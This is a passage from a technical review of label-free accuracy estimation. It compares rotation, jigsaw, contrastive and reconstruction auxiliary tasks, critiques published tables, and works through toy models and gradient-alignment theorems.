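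The gaps on the three real photograph sets were 2 to 3 points, well below the average of 7. But all three sets have true accuracies between 86% and 93%, while the average includes badly damaged synthetic sets. Sets with high accuracy may well scatter less around the line.

CIFAR-10.1 is the best case for seeing what the line adds, because its makers tried to copy the original collection procedure and the classifier's accuracy on the original test set is available. The network's accuracy was 94.75% on the original test set and 88.15% on CIFAR-10.1, a fall of 6.60 points. The line's estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was 91.89%, which implies a fall of 2.86 points, less than half the actual fall. Assuming that accuracy had not changed would give an error of 6.60 points, and using the line reduces that error to 3.74 points.

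Could the remaining gap be chance? CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images. At a true accuracy of 88.15%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8815 \times 0.1185}{2000}} \approx 0.0072,$$

or 0.72 points. The rotation accuracy has a sampling error too, of at most about 0.7 points if it is near 90%. If the slope is close to 1 and the two errors are independent, they combine to about 1 point. A gap of 3.74 points is more than three times that, so chance in the choice of images is an unlikely explanation. More probably, new photographs lower classification accuracy by more than the fitted line predicts from their effect on rotation. A larger unlabelled test set would not fix this.

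Sampling error matters more for small test sets. With 200 images, the standard error of the true accuracy alone would be 2.3 points, not far below the residual of the CIFAR-10 line.

### A separate line for each network

The slope and intercept describe one trained network, and carrying them over to another can go badly wrong. Deng and colleagues give both accuracies on the clean CIFAR-10 test set for five networks, along with the correlation for each across the 500 altered sets:

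| Network | Classification accuracy (%) | Rotation accuracy (%) | Pearson's $r$ across altered sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 92.53 | 91.32 | 0.990 |
| VGG-19 | 92.51 | 92.07 | 0.987 |
| ResNet-26 | 92.84 | 87.84 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.73 | 88.81 | 0.981 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 94.75 | 91.28 | 0.981 |

Within each network, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy are almost perfectly correlated as the images change. Across the five networks, however, the correlation between the two accuracies on clean images is −0.04. VGG-19, for example, has the highest rotation accuracy and the lowest classification accuracy.

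Five points can't establish that there is no relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.04 runs from about −0.89 to 0.87, and the classification accuracies vary by only 2.2 points. But the numbers do show that using one network's line to estimate another's accuracy can give large errors. If VGG-19's line had a slope of 1 and passed through its clean accuracies, it would put ResNet-44's classification accuracy at 89.25%, because ResNet-44 scores 3.26 points lower on rotations. ResNet-44's true accuracy is 93.73%, so the estimate is wrong even on clean pictures.

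The warden should therefore fit a new line after every retraining, even if the network's design stays the same. They can reuse the synthetic sets, but the new network has to score all of them.

### Auxiliary scores for choosing between models

Before Deng and colleagues used auxiliary scores to estimate accuracy, researchers had tried using them to choose between models. In *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019) asked whether the best network could be picked without labels, by its score on the self-supervised task. They trained networks of several designs and widths on ImageNet photographs without labels, then froze each network and used labels to fit a linear classifier to its features.

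The score on the self-supervised task was a good guide to classifier accuracy among networks of the same design, but not between designs. The widest VGG network had the highest rotation accuracy, yet a classifier on its features got only 22.7% right, compared with 53.7% for the widest RevNet50 network. VGG can classify well in general, since it reaches about 75% when it trains on labels from the start. Kolesnikov and colleagues think its last layers specialise in the rotation task and discard more general features. Classifiers built on its earlier layers did better.

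Joint training should reduce that problem, because the classification loss penalises an encoder that discards information the classifier needs. However, the results from the five CIFAR-10 networks suggest that joint training does not make rotation scores comparable between networks.

Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020) reported more encouraging results in *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?* Architecture search automatically tries many network designs to find a good one. They sampled 500 designs from each of two large families and trained each design from scratch, separately for labelled classification and for each of three self-supervised tasks: rotation, jigsaw puzzles and restoring colour to grey pictures. The rank correlation between self-supervised accuracy and classification accuracy was typically above 0.8 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Self-supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10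 also predicted how designs from one family would rank on labelled ImageNet classification, with a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.90 for labelled classification accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These results are compatible with the correlation of −0.04. Five hundred sampled designs include many poor ones, and a score can separate poor designs from good ones but fail to rank five good ones whose accuracies are within 2.2 points of each other. Liu and colleagues suspect a similar effect. Their correlations were higher in the more varied of their two families, where accuracies were further apart and training noise mattered less.

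Reed and colleagues had the highest correlations, all above 0.94, and their set-up helps explain the disagreement. They were choosing between augmentation policies, which determine how images are altered during contrastive training. In this training, an encoder learns to match two altered copies of the same image, so the encoders had never trained on the rotation task. The rotation predictor on top was a single linear layer. When they combined encoders of three different designs, the correlation was still 0.921.

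Rotation accuracy was a worse guide when the rotation predictor was more powerful. Using two layers instead of one raised rotation accuracy by 3.4 points on average but lowered the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.966 to 0.904. They explain this by saying that a larger predictor can learn rotation features of its own, so its score depends less on the encoder. Kolesnikov and colleagues had trained the entire network on rotation, which is the extreme case. Deng and colleagues fall in between because they use a single linear layer as the head but train the encoder on the rotation loss.

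The encoder's own contrastive accuracy was a poor predictor of a policy's quality. Among policies with a single type of alteration, the best had middling contrastive accuracy, and mediocre policies had both the highest and the lowest. Weak alterations make matching easy but teach the encoder little.

Even a highly correlated score can mislead when an algorithm optimises it. Reed and colleagues searched for a policy that minimised rotation error alone, and the resulting encoder reached 57.4% on ImageNet, compared with 64.2% for a standard policy that other researchers had tuned with labels. The search did as well, at 64.4%, only when it also rewarded policies that made the matching task harder. The policy from this second search had lower rotation accuracy than the standard policy (73.6% against 76.7%), although its classification accuracy was slightly higher.

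Later work has not produced a general rule. *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum* (2020) compared several tasks about the spatial layout of images and found no direct relationship between accuracy on these tasks and accuracy on the later classification task. Networks can solve such tasks through shortcuts, without learning useful features. *TransNAS-Bench-101* (2021) collected results for about 7,300 designs on seven tasks, including jigsaw puzzles, object classification and autoencoding, in which a network compresses an image and reconstructs it. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) re-examined those results and found that the 50 best designs for object classification also ranked near the top on other tasks, but a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on another. Autoencoding had the weakest correlation with the other tasks.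 *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) reports correlations of 0.785 and 0.820 between estimated and actual performance on CIFAR-10 in two training set-ups.

Language models are also difficult to compare across designs. Their basic training task, predicting the next piece of text, is self-supervised, and the cross-entropy loss measures how well they do it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) ranked 18 models from six families by this loss, and the ranking correlated at only 0.36 with their performance on reasoning tests. A combination of other statistics, computed from each model's predictions on worked solutions written by an expert, reached 0.81.

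Deng and colleagues list choosing between models without labels as future work. Fitting a separate line for each candidate avoids comparing raw rotation scores, but it may not be precise enough. Their five CIFAR-10 networks differ by at most 2.2 points on clean pictures, and their one estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was wrong by 3.7 points. A warden choosing between two good classifiers this way would need both lines to have similar errors, so that the errors cancel.

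## Jigsaw puzzles, contrastive matching and other auxiliary tasks

Researchers have used several other auxiliary tasks to estimate classifier accuracy. As with rotation, the score on the auxiliary task has to correlate with classification accuracy across test sets, and training on the task should not make the classifier worse.

### Jigsaw puzzles and colourisation

The jigsaw task cuts an image into tiles, shuffles them and joins them back together. The network then predicts the permutation, meaning which tile went where. Reed and colleagues use the four quadrants of the image, which have 24 possible arrangements, so guessing would score about 4%. Nine tiles would have 362,880 arrangements. The predictions can instead be limited to a preset list of permutations, as Liu and colleagues do.

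Deng and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with jigsaw in place of rotation, and calculated Pearson's $r$ across the altered test sets:

| Network | $r$, rotation | $r$, jigsaw | Classification accuracy with rotation (%) | Classification accuracy with jigsaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 92.84 | 90.90 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 93.73 | 91.81 |

Jigsaw accuracy also predicts classification accuracy well, though not quite as well as rotation accuracy does. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical distance from the line would be about 4.5 points for jigsaw and 3 for rotation. The larger problem is that adding the jigsaw task lowers classification accuracy by about two points. Deng and colleagues don't explain the loss. One possibility is that shuffling breaks up the animal and puts artificial edges through the middle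 of the picture, so the shared encoder uses some of its capacity on images that never occur in the main task. They also give no jigsaw estimates for real test sets.

In colourisation, the network receives a grey version of the picture and predicts the colour of every pixel. Liu and colleagues treat this as classification, with 313 colour classes in the version they cite. Deng and colleagues tried colourisation in a preliminary experiment and dropped it because removing the colour made learning the main task unstable. A shared encoder has to work without colour for the colourisation head, even though the classifier needs colour to tell a red fox from a grey one. Liu and colleagues avoided this conflict because their tasks did not share an encoder.

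### Training a network to match altered copies

*CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) replaces rotation with contrastive matching. Its training follows SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. Each picture in a batch of $N$ is turned into two altered copies by random cropping and colour changes. The encoder and a contrastive head turn each copy into a list of numbers, scaled so that the similarity of two copies is a number between −1 and 1. The network is trained to make the two copies of a picture similar to each other and different from the copies of every other picture in the batch.

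The loss for this task is called InfoNCE. Let $z$ and $z^{+}$ be the lists for two copies of the same picture, and let $z_j^{-}$ be the lists for the $2(N-1)$ copies of the other pictures. In its usual form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\ln \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(z \cdot z^{+}/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(z \cdot z_j^{-}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right match, so this is a cross-entropy like the one for rotation, except that the possible answers are the other copies in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.07. (Their printed formula leaves out $\tau$ and the first term of the denominator.)

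Joint training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the contrastive loss. Deng and colleagues used no such weight for rotation. Peng and colleagues chose the contrastive task partly because of a theorem that relates its loss to the classification loss.

The remaining steps are the same as for rotation, with 400 synthetic test sets for each dataset.

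### Contrastive accuracy on a batch of four

Contrastive accuracy is the share of altered copies that the network matches to the right original in the batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the altered copy of picture $i$ and the original picture $j$, then

$$a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} [\, i = \arg\max_j s_{ij} \,].$$

Take a batch of four of the warden's pictures, with invented similarities:

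| Altered copy | Elk | Wolf | Hare | Moose | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elk | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.84 | Moose (wrong) |
| Wolf | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.31 | Wolf |
| Hare | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.15 | Hare |
| Moose | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.88 | Moose |

Three of the four matches are right, so the contrastive accuracy is 75%. The elk is the only wrong match, and the margin is fairly small. With these four candidates and a temperature of 0.07, the network gives the elk a probability of 39% and the moose 61%, so the loss is 0.93. The loss for the wolf is only 0.004.

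If the moose had been in a different batch, the network would have matched the elk correctly and scored three out of three. The score therefore depends on which pictures share a batch, and on how many. Suppose each wrong candidate independently has a 1% chance of looking more similar than the right one. With three wrong candidates, as here, the network would be right 97% of the time. In a batch of 128, the same network with pictures of the same quality would have 127 wrong candidates and be right only 28% of the time.

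Rotation accuracy does not depend on batch size, because there are always four possible angles. With contrastive accuracy, the warden would have to use the same batch size to fit the line and to test a new site. Peng and colleagues trained their digit network in batches of 2,048 and the others in batches of 128. If they also used those sizes for testing, their contrastive accuracies for digits and photographs are not comparable.

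Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, so a batch from one camera could contain several originals that look almost the same. Contrastive accuracy would then be low even if every animal were easy to classify. Mixing pictures from many cameras would help, but a new valley may have only one camera.

### The reported estimates

On nine test sets, Peng and colleagues report the following results. The last three rows are averages over many corrupted sets.

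| Training data | Test set | Contrastive accuracy (%) | True accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) | Reported error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 14.19 | 23.42 | 23.94 | 0.52 |
| MNIST | USPS | 42.98 | 88.64 | 88.40 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.47 | 80.80 | 80.31 | 0.49 |
| COCO | Caltech | 98.43 | 96.08 | 96.88 | 0.80 |
| COCO | Pascal | 91.74 | 85.04 | 85.89 | 0.85 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 90.02 | 82.66 | 83.47 | 0.81 |
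| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | 80.60 | 73.71 | 74.55 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | 98.74 | 48.04 | 45.70 | 2.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet-C | 82.83 | 40.41 | 42.51 | 2.50 |

The mean absolute error over the first six sets is 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the rotation line on sets with the same names. Peng and colleagues report an overall error reduction of about 47% compared with the best earlier methods.

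The correlations are less impressive than the errors. The main table probably has its Pearson and rank correlation columns swapped. For CIFAR-10, it lists a Pearson's $r$ of 0.953 and a rank correlation of 0.957, but most of the later tables reverse these two numbers. It also lists an $r$ of 0.898 for COCO, while the text reports every $r$ as above 0.937 and every rank correlation as above 0.898. If the columns are switched, Pearson's $r$ is 0.954 on MNIST, 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.960 on CIFAR-100 and 0.962 on COCO.

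The same table also mislabels several of Deng and colleagues' Pearson's $r$ values as rank correlations. With the labels corrected, rotation has the higher $r$ on CIFAR-10 (0.981), and contrastive matching has the higher $r$ on CIFAR-100 and COCO. The two studies used different synthetic sets, so small differences mean little. Still, these correlations give no reason to expect errors seven times smaller.

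### Estimates for different classifiers

The comparison with rotation is flawed because the estimates are for different classifiers. Both studies used a DenseNet-40-12 for CIFAR-10, but the network trained with rotation classifies 88.15% of CIFAR-10.1 correctly, and the one trained with contrastive matching classifies 80.80% correctly. The rotation estimate is off by 3.74 points and the contrastive estimate by 0.49 points. Nobody has shown that either method would have done better on the other's classifier.

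The warden would prefer the first network for most purposes because its accuracy is 7.35 points higher, which is more than the error in its estimate.

Peng and colleagues argue that adding the contrastive task does not degrade the classifier. As evidence, they compare their networks with the classification-only networks that Deng and Zheng trained:

| Test set | Classification only (%) | With contrastive task (%) | Difference (points) |
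|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 23.42 | −2.04 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 88.64 | +24.56 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 96.08 | +2.68 |
| Pascal | 86.13 | 85.04 | −1.09 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 82.66 | −6.17 |

Accuracy fell on three of the five sets, and by more than six points on ImageNet. The comparison also leaves out CIFAR-10.1. The rise of almost 25 points on USPS is so large that something besides the auxiliary task, such as the length of training, may well have changed. A fair test would be to train the same network with and without the contrastive loss and keep everything else the same, as Deng and colleagues did for rotation.

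### Errors smaller than the fit suggests

The 0.49-point error on CIFAR-10.1 is smaller than the standard error of the true accuracy, which is 0.88 points for 2,000 images and an accuracy of 80.80%. Even a perfect method would often miss by more than 0.49 points. The synthetic CIFAR-10 sets also scatter around the line, and if their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, an $r$ of 0.957 implies that they typically fall 2.9 points from it. One close estimate could easily be luck, but six out of six within a point would be unlikely with that much scatter.

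The CIFAR-10.1 estimate also comes from extending the line beyond the synthetic sets. In the scatter plots, both accuracies on those sets stay below 80%, whereas CIFAR-10.1 has a contrastive accuracy of 88.47%. The relationship may well stay linear up to that level, but the synthetic sets don't test this.

In the COCO results, Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet share one network and should share one fitted line, but their three pairs of contrastive accuracy and estimated accuracy don't all lie on one. A line through the Caltech and ImageNet pairs gives 86.21% for Pascal, but the reported estimate is 85.89%. Peng and colleagues mention a "soft version" of both accuracies, which averages probabilities, whereas the formulas count correct answers. If they computed the estimates from the soft version but listed the hard one in the table, that would explain the mismatch.

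The errors reported for the corrupted sets should be mean absolute errors, that is, the gap between estimated and true accuracy averaged over 95 sets. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, however, the reported error equals the absolute difference between the average estimate and the average true accuracy, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, one estimate 5 points too high and another 5 points too low would give a mean absolute error of 5 but a difference between averages of 0. The two calculations agree only if every estimate misses in the same direction, which is unlikely for 95 sets, so the errors of 0.84 and 2.34 are best read as lower limits on the mean absolute error. On Tiny-ImageNet-C the reported error (2.50) is larger than the difference between the averages (2.10), as expected of a real mean absolute error.

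On corrupted CIFAR-100, contrastive accuracy averages 98.74% and classification accuracy averages 48.04%. Contrastive accuracy therefore has almost no room to rise as the pictures improve. Suppose it were 99.5% on a mildly damaged set and 98% on a badly damaged one, with classification accuracies of 65% and 35%. A line predicting classification accuracy from contrastive accuracy would then have a slope of 20. With 1,000 test pictures, contrastive accuracy has a standard error of about 0.35 points, which would become 7 points in the estimate of classification accuracy. A larger batch might help by making the matching harder.

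### Seeds, weights and recipes

Peng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different random seeds, loss weights, networks and contrastive recipes. A random seed fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The table gives the correlation across synthetic sets and the error on CIFAR-10.1:

| What changed | Setting | Pearson's $r$ | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
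| Random seed | 0 (default) | 0.957 | 0.49 |
| | 21 | 0.892 | 0.65 |
| | 42 | 0.869 | 0.51 |
| Loss weight $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.957 | 0.71 |
| | 0.1 | 0.933 | 2.87 |
| | 0.01 | 0.860 | 0.91 |
| | 0.001 | 0.957 | 0.49 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | 0.853 | 0.92 |
| | ResNet-34 | 0.854 | 0.63 |
| | VGG-11 | 0.816 | 1.17 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.863 | 0.77 |
| Augmentation recipe | MoCo v1 | 0.868 | 1.20 |
| | MoCo v2 | 0.893 | 0.88 |
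| | BYOL | 0.922 | 0.59 |

(For the loss weights, the values of $r$ come from the scatter plots, since the paper's own table seems to swap the two correlations again.)

Changing only the seed lowers $r$ from 0.957 to 0.892 or 0.869, about as much as most of the deliberate changes do. Peng and colleagues conclude that the default SimCLR settings work best, because $r$ peaks there whether they vary the cropping, the colour changes or the temperature. But the default run appears to be the one with seed 0, and with the other two seeds the default settings do no better than many of the alternatives. The jagged results for cropping also look like chance. As the crops get more aggressive, $r$ rises from 0.845 to 0.957 at the default, then falls to 0.816 and rises again to 0.910. Telling a good setting from a lucky run would require several seeds per setting.

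The correlation also varies more between networks than it does for rotation. All five CIFAR-10 networks had an $r$ of at least 0.975 for rotation, but four of the five are below 0.87 here. If accuracy across the synthetic sets had a standard deviation of 15 points, the VGG-11 line would have a typical error of 8.7 points on those sets, yet its reported error on CIFAR-10.1 is 1.17 points.

The loss weights are the most awkward result for anyone who wants to use the method. A weight of 0.1 gives a high correlation and the worst error, 2.87 points. A weight of 0.01 gives a much lower correlation and an error of 0.91. The warden can calculate $r$ on synthetic sets, but it would not have pointed to the weight with the smallest error. (The correlations for weights of 1 and 0.001 are identical to three decimal places, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two separately trained networks. One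 of them may be a copying mistake.)

Choosing the weight by its error requires the labels of CIFAR-10.1. The headline error of 0.49 points comes from the weight that did best on that test set, and the same is true of the other settings in these comparisons. Peng and colleagues describe no separate labelled set for the choice. If they did choose by these errors, 0.49 is too optimistic, and an error between 0.5 and 3 points would be a better guide to what an arbitrary reasonable setting gives. That could still be better than rotation's 3.74, though for a weaker classifier.

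They also tried training the encoder on the contrastive task first and then fine-tuning it on labels. The correlation was 0.900 and the error 1.00, but the classifier got only 61.20% of CIFAR-10.1 right.

A year later, the first author published a method with no auxiliary task. *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy from the scores that an ordinary classifier gives to its classes. The paper mentions the rotation and contrastive methods as earlier work but doesn't compare its own method with either, so there is no direct test of the contrastive approach against its successor.

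### Reconstructing the picture

Research on self-driving cars forms a separate line of work on auxiliary tasks. The main task there is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The aim is to estimate the segmentation score for each picture as the car drives. The usual score is the mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, calculated for each class and then averaged.

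Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, trained an autoencoder on the same images as the segmentation network and found that the autoencoder's reconstruction quality predicted segmentation performance well. However, the autoencoder is a separate network, so it can detect only that images are unfamiliar and has no access to the segmentation network's features.

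*Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder* (Bär, Klingner and colleagues, 2022) uses the quality of image reconstruction to estimate segmentation performance. Bär and colleagues froze a trained segmentation network and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input image from the encoder's features. They froze the network because joint training had made segmentation worse in preliminary experiments. Freezing also makes it possible to add the estimate to a network already in use, which rotation prediction as Deng and colleagues set it up does not allow.

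Reconstruction has no right or wrong answers to count. Bär and colleagues measure its quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared error}).$$

A mean squared error of 0.01 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and an error of 0.001 gives 30. A quadratic curve maps this ratio to the segmentation score. It was fit on clean and distorted versions of 59 street pictures from the town of Lindau. The distortions were random noise, salt-and-pepper noise and two kinds of adversarial change, each at 12 strengths.

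On 441 images from Frankfurt and Münster, treated in the same ways, the correlation was 0.90 and the mean absolute error was 10.1 points. On KITTI, a driving dataset from another source, the correlation fell to 0.73 and the error rose to 11.6 points. Refitting the curve on 50 labelled KITTI images reduced the error to 8.0 points. These errors are larger than those for rotation, but they are for single images, and averaging over a whole test set would remove some of the scatter.

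On clean pictures, however, the correlation for the decoder that Bär and colleagues chose was −0.01 on Lindau and −0.42 on KITTI. It was also rather low among pictures with the same strength of distortion. They conclude that the overall correlation is high only because stronger distortion lowers both the reconstruction and segmentation scores. A car could therefore use reconstruction quality to detect that its camera image is badly damaged, but not to determine which of two undamaged scenes the network segments better. The same effect may inflate the rotation and contrastive correlations.

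Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt (2023) improved the estimates in a follow-up, *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, by changing how the decoder is initialized and what it shares with the segmentation network. They also found that the set-up with the highest Pearson correlation did not always give the best predictions, as was the case with Peng and colleagues' loss weights.

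Klingner, Bar and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, used depth estimation as the second task and averaged over successive video frames, which reduced the error but added a short delay. In the comparison by Bär and colleagues, the depth method had a mean absolute error of 6.0 points on KITTI when its training included KITTI video, lower than that of reconstruction. However, the method needs a laser scanner to check the depths while the car is driving, and a wildlife camera does not have one.

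### Masked pictures, graphs, text and medical images

Masked reconstruction, in which a network fills in hidden patches of a picture, is now a common way to learn features without labels and would be a natural next auxiliary task to try. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a line from its error to classification accuracy. One likely obstacle is that some pictures are easier to fill in than others. A blurred picture has little fine detail, so a network may reconstruct it more accurately but classify it less accurately. The distortions that Bär and colleagues tested did not include blur.

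Peng and colleagues named text and graphs as future work for the contrastive method. *Online GNN Evaluation Under Test-time Graph Distribution Shifts* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest method for graphs. A graph here is a set of linked items, such as accounts connected by payments, and the network classifies the items. The method trains a fresh copy of the network on the unlabelled test graph, using the original network's predictions as labels. Training stops when the copy's features reconstruct the graph's links about as well as the original's features do. The score is the distance between the two networks' weights, and a larger distance suggests more errors. Reconstructing the links is a self-supervised task, but the method uses its accuracy only to decide when to stop training, not directly to estimate the classifier's accuracy.

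The 2024 energy method includes a text test in which the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, but it again uses only the classifier's own scores. In recent medical work, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also relies on the classifier's outputs, comparing estimates based on confidence, entropy and similar scores on data that include heart images. Published evidence for auxiliary accuracy as an estimate of classification accuracy thus comes almost entirely from rotation, jigsaw and contrastive matching on a few image benchmarks.

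## Why the two accuracies fall together

The rotation task uses every image at all four angles, so its labels are independent of the image's class. If rotation accuracy and classification accuracy still fall together from one test set to the next, the correlation must come from the images and the features that the network computes from them.

The usual explanation is that a shift damages features that both heads use. Fog, for example, weakens the features that respond to legs, ears and antlers. These features help the network tell an elk from a wolf and an upright animal from an upside-down one.

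Sun and colleagues, who introduced test-time training, mentioned a result for individual images that fits this explanation. About 80% of test images had a rotation loss below a certain threshold, and the other 20% included most of the ones the classifier got wrong. They brought this up only as a way to save computing time and had not tested it thoroughly.

The shared encoder may not fully explain why the two accuracies fall together. Blur also removes information from the picture, so even two networks with nothing in common would both do worse. In the driving research, Löhdefink and colleagues used a separate network as the autoencoder, and its reconstruction quality still predicted segmentation performance well. A high correlation across blurred and noisy test sets therefore isn't enough to determine how much of the link comes from sharing an encoder.

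### A small model with one disturbance

A toy network shows how a single disturbance can lower both accuracies. The shared encoder multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $A$ to get the features $Ax$. The classification head has a unit weight vector $v$ and chooses between two classes by the sign of its score $v^\top A x$. The rotation head has a unit weight vector $w$ and chooses between upright and upside down by the sign of $w^\top A x$.

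Count a score as positive when it points to the right answer. On clean pictures, suppose the classification score averages $m$ and the rotation score averages $q$, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A shift then adds independent noise with variance $t^2$ to every feature. The averages stay the same, but the variance of each score rises to $1 + t^2$, so the two accuracies are

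$$c = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right), \qquad a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $u$ standard deviations above its mean. With $m = 1.5$ and $q = 2$, the accuracies are:

| Noise variance $t^2$ | Rotation accuracy (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 77.3 |
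| 8 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| 15 | 69.1 | 64.6 |

These five data points have a Pearson's $r$ of 0.996, and a least-squares line fits each to within 1.4 percentage points. The true relation is curved, however, with classification accuracy falling by about 1.4 points per point of rotation accuracy at the clean end and by 0.8 at the damaged end. A straight line is a good approximation over a limited range, and it gets worse near 100%.

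The more important condition is that every shift must disturb both heads in the same proportion. Suppose $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, and a new site adds noise of variance 3 only along $v$, the combination of features that the classification head uses. Classification accuracy falls to 77.3%, but rotation accuracy stays at 97.7%, so the line estimates a classification accuracy of 92.0%. New photographs with difficult poses could have a milder effect of this kind. That would fit the result on CIFAR-10.1, where the classifier lost more accuracy than the rotation line predicted.

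The method still works with perpendicular heads when the noise is the same in every direction. The noise then changes the two scores independently, so the heads tend to fail on different pictures, but their accuracies still follow the table. The method needs a common level of damage, but the two tasks don't have to use the features in similar ways.

### When a rotation step helps classification

Sun and colleagues studied the related question of when reducing the rotation loss on an unlabelled picture also reduces the classification loss. Their standard version of test-time training makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of one test picture and uses them to update the shared encoder in ten small steps that lower the rotation loss. It then classifies the picture and discards the update. The online version takes one step per picture and keeps the updates.

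They begin with the same two-layer linear network, except that both heads now predict numbers. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the correct values, and let $e_1 = y_1 - v^\top A x$ and $e_2 = y_2 - w^\top A x$ be the errors. The losses are $\tfrac12 e_1^2$ and $\tfrac12 e_2^2$. One step of size $\eta$ on the auxiliary loss changes the encoder to

$$A' = A + \eta\, e_2\, w x^\top,$$

which changes the main error to

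$$e_1' = e_1 - \eta\, e_2\, (v^\top w)(x^\top x).$$

If $e_1 = 0.4$, $e_2 = 0.2$, $v^\top w = 0.5$ and $x^\top x = 1$, a step of size 1 reduces the main error from 0.4 to 0.3. A step of size 4 would reduce it to zero, but calculating that size requires knowing $y_1$. A small step reduces the main error whenever the two errors have the same sign and $v^\top w$ is positive, or they have opposite signs and $v^\top w$ is negative. If the heads are perpendicular, $v^\top w$ is zero and the step has no effect on the main task.

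The general result uses the gradient of each loss, written $\nabla$, which lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. The inner product of two gradients, $\langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is positive, a small enough gradient descent step on the auxiliary loss $l_s$ also lowers the main loss $l_m$.

The theorem makes "small enough" precise. It assumes that the main loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the weights $\theta$. The loss must also be $\beta$-smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and neither gradient may be longer than $G$. If the inner product is greater than some positive $\varepsilon$, then one step of size $\eta = \varepsilon / (\beta G^2)$ lowers the main loss. The key step in the proof is an inequality that follows from smoothness:

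$$l_m(\theta - \eta \nabla l_s) \le l_m(\theta) - \eta \langle \nabla l_m, \nabla l_s \rangle + \frac{\beta \eta^2}{2} \lVert \nabla l_s \rVert^2.$$

The middle term lowers the loss by more than $\eta\varepsilon$, and the last term raises it by at most $\beta\eta^2 G^2/2$. At the chosen step size, the loss falls by at least $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. This inequality doesn't need convexity, so it can apply to a deep network, whose loss is not convex. But $\beta$ and $G$ can be very large for such a network, so the step size covered by the guarantee may be tiny.

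Sun and colleagues tested the idea on a real network, using the 75 test sets of CIFAR-10-C. For each set, they averaged the inner product of the two gradients on the shared encoder and measured how much test-time training reduced the classification error. The correlation between the two quantities was 0.93 for standard test-time training and 0.89 for the online version.

These correlations concern improvement after an update, whereas an accuracy estimate concerns accuracy before any update. In the toy network with perpendicular heads, the inner product of the gradients is zero on every picture, yet the two accuracies fall together almost perfectly. So gradient alignment is not necessary for the fitted line to work, nor is it sufficient, because a positive inner product doesn't determine the ratio between the two drops in accuracy.

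The size of the inner product also depends on the gradients' lengths. In the linear example it equals $e_1 e_2 (v^\top w)(x^\top x)$, which is largest where both errors are large. Severely corrupted sets have large errors and the most room for improvement, so part of the 0.93 may reflect severity. This would mildly support the shared-feature explanation, because it would mean both errors grow together, but the experiment does not separate severity from alignment.

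### The contrastive bound

For the contrastive method, Peng and colleagues cite a theorem about the level of the loss. It comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos is a Ladder*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f^\star) - O(M^{-1/2}) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}^{\mu}_{\text{CE}}(f^\star) + \ln\frac{M}{K} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}(f^\star) + O(M^{-1/2}).$$

- $f^\star$ is the encoder with the lowest possible contrastive loss.
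- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}$ is that contrastive loss, with $M$ wrong candidates for each match.
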